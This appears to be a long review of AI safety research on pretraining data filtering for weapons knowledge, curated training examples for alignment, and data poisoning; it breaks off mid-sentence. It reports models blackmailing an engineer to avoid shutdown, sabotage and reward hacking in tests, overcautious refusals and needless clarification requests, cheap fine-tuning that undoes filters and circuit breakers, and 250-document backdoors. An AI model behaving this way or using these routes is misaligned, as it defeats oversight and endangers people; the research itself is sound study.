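The base rate and the second classifier's error rates are invented. The other figures roughly match a real filter described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The filter's keyword list removed 8.42% of about 410 million documents. On labelled test documents, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. More than a third of those test documents were harmful, so precision would be much lower in a corpus where only one in 200 documents is harmful.

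At the average length in that corpus, 40,000 harmful documents would contain about 50 million tokens. Many would probably mention the subject only in passing, since a keyword list is unlikely to miss a document full of technical terms. The greater worry is a detailed document that uses unusual vocabulary or another language. O'Brien and colleagues filtered an English corpus, so their results don't cover other languages.

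Recall can also make a filter look more thorough than it is, because the same fact may appear in many documents. If a fact appears in 50 documents and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A model might not learn the fact from a single document, and whether it does may depend on the model's size.

### How much knowledge disappears?

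Anthropic tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding it. One of the simplest looked for names from a list. Another flagged any document that a "canary" model, specialized in harmful text, predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The two most accurate methods used language models as judges. One prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules, and the other used a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

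The researchers had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless documents, and a version without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On this test, the prompted Sonnet achieved an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.)

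Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the small model scanned it. Chen and colleagues then added Sonnet as a second step, but this made the filter worse. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained with no filtering.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that a written prompt may convey what counts as harmful less well than labelled examples do. The test may also have overstated Sonnet's performance, because Sonnet had written the documents. A second step that reviews only what the first has flagged can only return documents to the corpus, including any harmful ones it wrongly clears. A high score on a classifier test is therefore weak evidence that a filter works until someone trains a model on the filtered data.

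With the small model alone, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, which is correct but easy to misread because it refers to accuracy above chance. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%.

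Each measurement has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%. At the chosen threshold, the filter caused no significant loss on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model, which Chen and colleagues describe only as medium-sized, knew little about the subject to begin with. We can't tell from this result what the same filter would do to a model that can answer most of the questions.

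O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, achieved a larger reduction. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They built the keyword list by having a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from research papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as relevant. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a second classifier, which they had trained on about 198,000 documents. They set its threshold very low so that it would miss little. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

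The researchers also compared different combinations of the two stages. Training ended with a shorter phase that used more scientific and instructional text, and they could filter that phase's data differently from the rest.

| Filter | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, answers not shown | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
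| Keywords, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Chance accuracy is 25% in every column. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, the keyword filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. It removed the entire margin when the prompt left out the four answers and the model was scored on which one it gave the highest probability.

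The filtered model may have done better when it could see the options because it could eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. WMDP makes this fairly easy. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three got right this way, but other clues may remain. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit clues in the test.

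A test of this kind can therefore overstate what a filtered model knows. It can also miss what matters most about a dangerous model, because WMDP tests facts rather than troubleshooting. The student with the failing virus experiment needs help working out what went wrong. A model might know the facts and still do that badly, or it might do it quite well by reasoning from general biology. None of these studies measured whether filtering makes a model less useful to someone doing laboratory work.

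Average scores can also hide large differences between subjects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from amino-acid sequences instead of words. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models' predictions matched laboratory results, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match.

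In the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the average correlation on 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. The reduction was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The reductions may differ because the unfiltered models were already worse at some families, which left less performance for filtering to remove. A developer who saw only the average would overestimate how much the filter had reduced the model's ability to predict influenza mutations.

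### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long, useful article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

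The paper tests two versions of the method. In the first, medical words stay in the training text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The second also replaces those words with a placeholder, which removes more knowledge but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Rathi and Radford express the medical loss as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering.

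The 7,000-fold slowdown measures computing power rather than medical knowledge. The computing power needed to train a model well grows roughly with the square of its size, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 20 million. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million parameters, so the exact multiple probably depends on extending the measured trend below that size, though the effect is clearly large. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. When asked open questions, they produced sentences such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and their answers were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

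The hard part is deciding which tokens to remove. A word like "virus" may concern medicine or computer security, depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford labeled each token based on which internal features of another language model it activated, then trained a small classifier to imitate those labels. Even their best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped labels at random to add more errors, filtering quickly became much less effective.

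A developer can partly compensate for a poor classifier by removing far more text. Larger models can often learn the subjects the developer wants to keep from the remaining text, although Rathi and Radford found that more aggressive filters still reduced performance in all areas. Their experiment used random classifier errors, spread evenly over the subject being removed. A real classifier might consistently miss one narrow topic, leaving the model's knowledge of it almost intact while the overall error rate looks low.

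### How cheaply can someone put the knowledge back?

Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further on the material the developer removed. This is the obvious threat for open-weight models. It matters less for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, unless someone steals the parameters or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the work. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles,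 but fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

Other studies found filtering much easier to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material. They removed the 20% of the corpus most related to medicine, then measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, perhaps a few dozen papers.

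The paper's own method, DETER, adds suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes it worse at predicting them. This raised the fine-tuning needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens. With token filtering alone, the figure was 230,000.

| Study | Largest model tested (parameters) | Training needed to match the unfiltered twin |
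|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | More than 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

Part of the large gap between the first two rows probably comes from a difference in what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, while answering WMDP questions requires specific facts. The models and filters also differed. No single number therefore describes how resistant filtering is to tampering, and a developer who quotes a figure should also say what the attacker was trying to recover.

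DETER's improvement grew with model size, from three-fold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold, which is impressive for such a simple method. But Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens. Fine-tuning on that much text takes roughly a minute on one modern AI chip. Suppression also relies on the same classifier that filtering uses. If the classifier misses a harmful document, the model learns from it as usual, and if it wrongly selects a useful one, training may push the model away from that knowledge.

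Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost ability of their protein models by fine-tuning them on the virus data that had been removed, which cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. They also estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost under $100, because one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing time. That estimate is slightly too low for a full reversal, since the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered model after those runs. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to fine-tune a model could continue for several thousand more steps at little extra cost.

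EleutherAI's researchers think that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and someone who wanted dangerous instructions might struggle to find enough of them or to tell correct ones from wrong ones. This seems right for an amateur. A trained biologist could select relevant papers much more easily, and most of the sequences removed from protein models' training data are public, so there is hardly any obstacle to getting them. The researchers claim only that their filter provides resistance, which they hope will be enough against people who have little data.

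### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A filtered model can use the missing information without retraining if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract for each question.

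This is a serious weakness for agents, which can search the web and read papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. That is a good answer when the task is only to find a fact in an abstract. It is less convincing when someone needs help combining several papers or adapting a published method, because a model that reads well could do much of the work that a novice can't. The experiment doesn't settle this, since every question could be answered from a single short text that the researchers had already found.

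Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, which filtering alone did not do. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts. Combining filtering with circuit breaking looks much more promising for a hosted model whose users can't fine-tune it. However, O'Brien and colleagues tested the combination only on base models answering single questions, not on chatbots or agents.

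Filtering may also make other safeguards easier to apply. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary questions. The models whose training data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford also argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a forbidden subject instead of recalling the answer, which gives a monitor more text to inspect. They didn't test this, and the extra text helps only if it is informative.

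### What legitimate users lose

In the studies so far, filtering has caused only small measured losses outside the target subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword filter that removed about a twelfth of the documents in the main training phase. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points, partly because the researchers replaced the removed documents with other scientific text. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering hardly affected predictions for non-viral proteins.

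Filtering weakens a model more in subjects close to the removed material than in distant ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering slightly reduced performance on biology questions but had no effect on other sciences. Glarou and Jaggi likewise found that removing medical material reduced knowledge of biology more than general knowledge. The subjects closest to biological weapons include vaccine research and the surveillance of new diseases. A model that is slightly worse at biology on average might be much worse at those, and the loss would barely show up in a general test.

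Filters that target only the most dangerous details seem to work less well than broader ones. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach a similar view of niche scientific topics and of traits such as toxicity and the willingness to refuse. Changing how a model behaves may depend more on adding good examples than on removing bad ones. Casper and colleagues note that computer security is especially hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack a system is closely tied to that needed to defend it.

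Developers must therefore choose between a narrow filter that may not remove enough and a broad one that also removes useful science. Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with the same capabilities for a vaccine researcher as for a stranger. The company has also explored confining dual-use knowledge to a part of the model's parameters that it can remove.

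Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users. The developer wouldn't need to pretrain twice, because it could teach the filtered model the missing material afterwards. EleutherAI proposes giving trusted users access to a database of dual-use papers, so that the model's ability to use information in its prompt would become an advantage. Both proposals rely on missing knowledge being easy to restore, which also helps attackers. They make sense for a hosted model, as long as the developer vets people well and public users can't find the same papers through a search tool.

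### Would filtering work on the largest models?

How filtering scales gives some reason for optimism. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues saw the same with viral proteins. In both cases, this was because the unfiltered models gained more from increasing size than the filtered ones did. Restoring the protein models' abilities also took more resources as size increased. If that trend continued, it could become a real obstacle to anyone trying this with much larger models, but tests on a few sizes up to 3 billion parameters can't establish that it will.

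The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this indirectly, reporting that large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. The paper is about filtering for quality, not danger, so it doesn't show that large models would learn weapons knowledge from a few leftover documents. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

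Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could get basic French out of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, even though it learned from English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French. Maiwald and colleagues also provide some support for the Frontier Model Forum's warning that models can assemble a capability from innocuous pieces. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap on viral proteins between it and its unfiltered counterpart, which had not been fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so a difference remained when both received it.

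The public evidence from a much larger language model is discouraging but hard to interpret. Goldman (2025) reported in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* that OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, for hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that found the filtering ineffective. Because developers disclose so little about their filters, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's were too narrow or the model learned the subject from the remaining data.

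## Can well-chosen training examples make a model behave better?

Filtering can limit what a model knows, but an agent needs no specialist knowledge to blackmail an engineer so that it won't be shut down. Whether it does so depends on the model's tendencies, which developers influence mostly by adding training material. In several recent experiments, well-chosen examples cut bad behaviour in tests by more than half, sometimes almost to zero. The gains are largest in situations that resemble the examples and less consistent when the model works as an agent. In one experiment, a small amount of contrary training undid most of the gains.

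### Four kinds of example

The simplest kind of training example is a demonstration, a good answer that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. Developers also use ranked pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. They can train a separate reward model on the pairs and use its scores in reinforcement learning, or adjust the language model directly to favour the better answers. OpenAI combined demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT in 2022, and other developers built on that method.

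Synthetic documents are texts such as news features, research papers or short stories in which an AI behaves well. A language model writes them to look like ordinary web text. The model being trained learns from them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Developers can mix them in from the start of training or save them for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't write the answers but still chooses the tasks and the graders that score the model's attempts. Those choices determine which behaviour the training reinforces.

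How much each kind contributes seems to vary between companies. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had received supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, but no reinforcement learning. These versions scored almost the same as the released models on a range of safety tests. Demonstrations therefore look like a good place to intervene, though the comparison can't separate their effect from that of pretraining. One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, and Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other companies' models.

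### Changing 1% of the corpus

The web contains a lot of text about AI going wrong, from HAL 9000 to technical papers on deception. A model told that it is an AI might predict that it will behave like the AIs in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

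The researchers first built a test by having Claude Opus 4.5 read articles and interviews about AI safety and write 2,671 questions. Each question describes a dilemma and offers one good and one bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For each of these questions, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well, and about as many in which it chooses badly. Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook, for which the researchers generated no documents.

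The researchers trained one of the four models on the unfiltered corpus. For another, they used a blocklist to remove any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". They replaced the removed documents, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with repeats of other documents. They trained the last two models on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the tokens, using the bad examples for one model and the good examples for the other.

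All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about 2 million demonstrations and 260,000 ranked pairs. The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the bad action. In the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
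|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples made a large difference, which remained after post-training. When not instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen them chose badly 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The examples also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by about 4 points.

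The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions, and after post-training the model that had seen them did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. But when they added bad examples only during midtraining, the model still chose badly 42% of the time after post-training. These results give some support to the idea that stories about bad AIs produce bad AIs, but the effect depends on timing in ways that nobody has explained.

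### Why adding worked better than removing

The blocklist removed nearly all discussion of AI, good and bad. The resulting model was trained on very few examples of an AI facing a hard choice, so it had little to draw on when a question put it in that position. Its answers on personality tests also moved towards chance. The synthetic documents showed an AI making the choice and explained why it rejected the alternative. Combining the blocklist with these documents helped slightly more than using the documents alone, with the model choosing badly on 7% of article questions after post-training, compared with 9%.

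But the comparison was somewhat unfair to filtering, because the researchers wrote the documents for the test's dilemmas and used only a crude keyword filter. The textbook questions reduce this problem only partly, because the same model wrote them in the same format about similar risks. The researchers also tried stories about kindly AIs in other settings, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well, and Tice and colleagues think the close match between documents and questions may be the main reason for their best results.

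Still, a study of a different kind of harm found the same pattern. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used classifiers to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). After ordinary safety post-training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, unrelated to safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

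| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With unsafe text rewritten to add context and warnings | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With articles explaining why such requests are harmful as well | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it never learned to recognize anything unsafe. This is consistent with the evidence that filtering removes dangerous knowledge, because removing knowledge doesn't teach a model to refuse.

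Maini and colleagues reduced the success rate further, to 8.4%, by marking harmful passages in the training data with a special tag. While the model writes an answer, their software discards the continuations in which the tag is most likely to come next. More than a third of the total improvement therefore depends on the tags and this filtering, rather than on the rewritten text, refusals and articles.

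### What two-option questions measure

Small models can't carry out long tasks, but they can choose between two actions, so researchers can use questions like those in Alignment Pretraining to compare many training recipes with little compute. The scores do reflect real differences in how models are trained or instructed to behave. Models that the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to behave badly chose the bad action much more often. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

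That last result shows that the right answers are obvious, so a capable model that was hiding its aims could score as well as an honest one. The questions also state the dilemma and list the options, while an agent halfway through a long task has to notice for itself that a shortcut would mean deceiving someone.

A good score doesn't require this kind of pretraining either. With the same prompt, the ordinary open-weight models OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B chose the bad action on 8% and 13% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The OLMo models are more capable, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but it leaves open how much the synthetic documents would add to a stronger training recipe.

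### Teaching the reasons as well as the actions

Anthropic has tried similar methods on much larger models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the problem in Claude 4 largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. In a fictional scenario where it could send emails and use other tools, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave.

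The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI resisted the temptation. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged Claude to think about its ethical obligations, and deleted the instruction before training. Both sets showed the right action, but the new one also included the reasons for it, and training on it reduced the rate to about 3%. A larger version of the new set, with 85 million tokens, reduced the rate to about 1%.

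A third set of examples worked as well with only 3 million tokens, even though it looked much less like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants the model to behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their number.

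Training on close copies of a test can also make the test useless as a measure of general behavior. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the blackmail scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

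Anthropic's researchers also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. It isn't clear why stories worked for Anthropic and not for Tice and colleagues. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories explained the characters' reasoning, but the researchers say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

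Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports more difficulty with training on documents. Early versions of Gemini 3 Flash trained this way could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, and the team spent weeks without a positive result. Training on demonstrations worked better, including in tests that differed from the training examples. Ranked pairs sometimes worked slightly better still, but they were harder to use.

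The team also found that a set of examples can do harm even when each one is sensible on its own. To teach Gemini when to check what a user meant, they wrote examples in which it asked for clarification. The model then began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", a problem that reviewing the examples one by one would not have revealed.

Researchers disagree about when to introduce such material. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents used to train models with up to 3 billion parameters. The reflections improved the models' choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when included throughout pretraining, but not when added only at the end. With the early start, the larger model scored about 19 percentage points higher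 on the dilemmas. Adding the reflections only at the end did make the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. After post-training, a model that saw good examples only in the last 1% of training chose badly on 15% of article questions, compared with 13% for one that saw them throughout. The two studies may differ because Tice and colleagues' documents depicted the same dilemmas as their test, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that were further from anything in the reflections. If so, late examples may be enough for situations a developer can foresee, and an early start may matter more for the rest.

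### Do the gains extend to agents and unfamiliar situations?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Alignment Pretraining on a model about the size of its o4-mini reasoning model. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the documents' effect.

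On the original two-option questions, the version with good examples did best and the one with bad examples did worst, though the gaps were smaller than before. On most chat tests, those two versions scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On agent tests, which included chances to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible coding problems, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The documents may simply have made safety a more prominent topic for the model, however their stories ended. OpenAI tested only one set of documents and says 340 million tokens may be too few.

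Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that even a large effect from training documents can be fragile. They invented a job in which a model chooses a crew for a trading voyage, and wrote documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when another crew is cheaper. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of these documents, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

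This result is less surprising given that the other 8,028 examples didn't show what to do in a conflict, and only the 164 did. A company's demonstrations would presumably include many that support its principles, but probably also some mistakes. Conversation did not reveal the damage, since both versions of the model could recite the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. Even when every example followed the other five, the model obeyed the missing two only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. In experiments with a smaller model, reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect. That model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheaper crew.

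Choosing better tasks for reinforcement learning has given more encouraging results. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to training chats about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved slightly faster than with the plain chats. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues mixed a small share of conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction into OpenAI's usual training tasks (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). The resulting model scored higher on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and harmful behaviour by agents, than a model trained with the same amount of computing.

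Some of that improvement extended beyond the kinds of situations in the training examples. A model trained on these traits only in conversations about health also did better on tests of deception and reward hacking. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character affected it less than the comparison model. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also worsened its behaviour less, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the chosen traits.

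### What the averages leave out

Nearly all these results are averages, which don't show how the failures are spread. A 9% failure rate on 2,671 questions could mean that the model has a 9% chance of choosing badly on every question, or that it always chooses badly on about 240 of them and never on the others. In the second case, some situations would reliably produce the bad action, and a user or an attacker could encounter them repeatedly.

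Minder and colleagues used a somewhat stricter measure, counting most jailbreaks as successful if any of five answers complied. Five is still far fewer than the 10,000 answers per request that Angell and colleagues sampled.

Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail and sabotage tests. Kutasov and colleagues call the resulting model far safer, but say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training tasks encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that about 56,000 synthetic documents did not keep reward hacking from leading to broader misalignment in a model with 70 billion parameters.

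## Which faults survive careful data curation?

Developers curate training data by judging whether each document or example is acceptable, but some faults are almost impossible to detect this way. A few hundred planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, harmless-looking text generated by another model can pass on that model's traits, and training a model on one bad habit can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers it learns from, so developers can't inspect them before training begins. Researchers have found partial remedies for all of these problems, but most work best when the developer already knows what the fault is.

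### A few hundred documents in a huge corpus

Data poisoning means planting material in a training set to change how a model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They chose a mild backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger.

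The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At the same average length, 0.1% of the tokens would be about 155,000 documents, so assuming that an attacker needed 0.1% would overestimate the number of documents required about 600-fold.

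The percentage of clean documents in a corpus is a poor measure of safety. If a developer showed that 99.9999% of a corpus of 400 million documents was clean, up to 400 could still be bad. As the corpus grows, the same percentage allows more bad documents, while the number needed for a backdoor stays about the same.

The likely explanation is that ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model learned from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. However, a different backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German, slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data alone.

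They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included some examples in which it complied after a trigger. The number of these examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or slightly different, and its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed.

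The study does not show that an outsider could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial model. It did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. More complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular setting, might also require more poisoned documents. Commercial models also train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the study.

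Developers can filter the data, search the finished model for backdoors and continue training on clean text. They also have the advantage of inspecting both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents. A filter that caught 98% of 250 poisoned documents would leave only five, probably too few to matter. But a filter's recall on weapons research is not evidence that it would catch a form of poisoning nobody thought to look for.

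### Traits hidden in harmless text

Companies often train new models on text that earlier models wrote, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that such text can transmit traits that no reader could find in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those numbers alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after Cloud's team had removed numbers with negative associations.

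Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simplified version, the student starts with parameters *θ*, and the teacher has parameters *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small change that gave it the trait. On any given input, their outputs differ by about *Jδ*, where *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in each parameter. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

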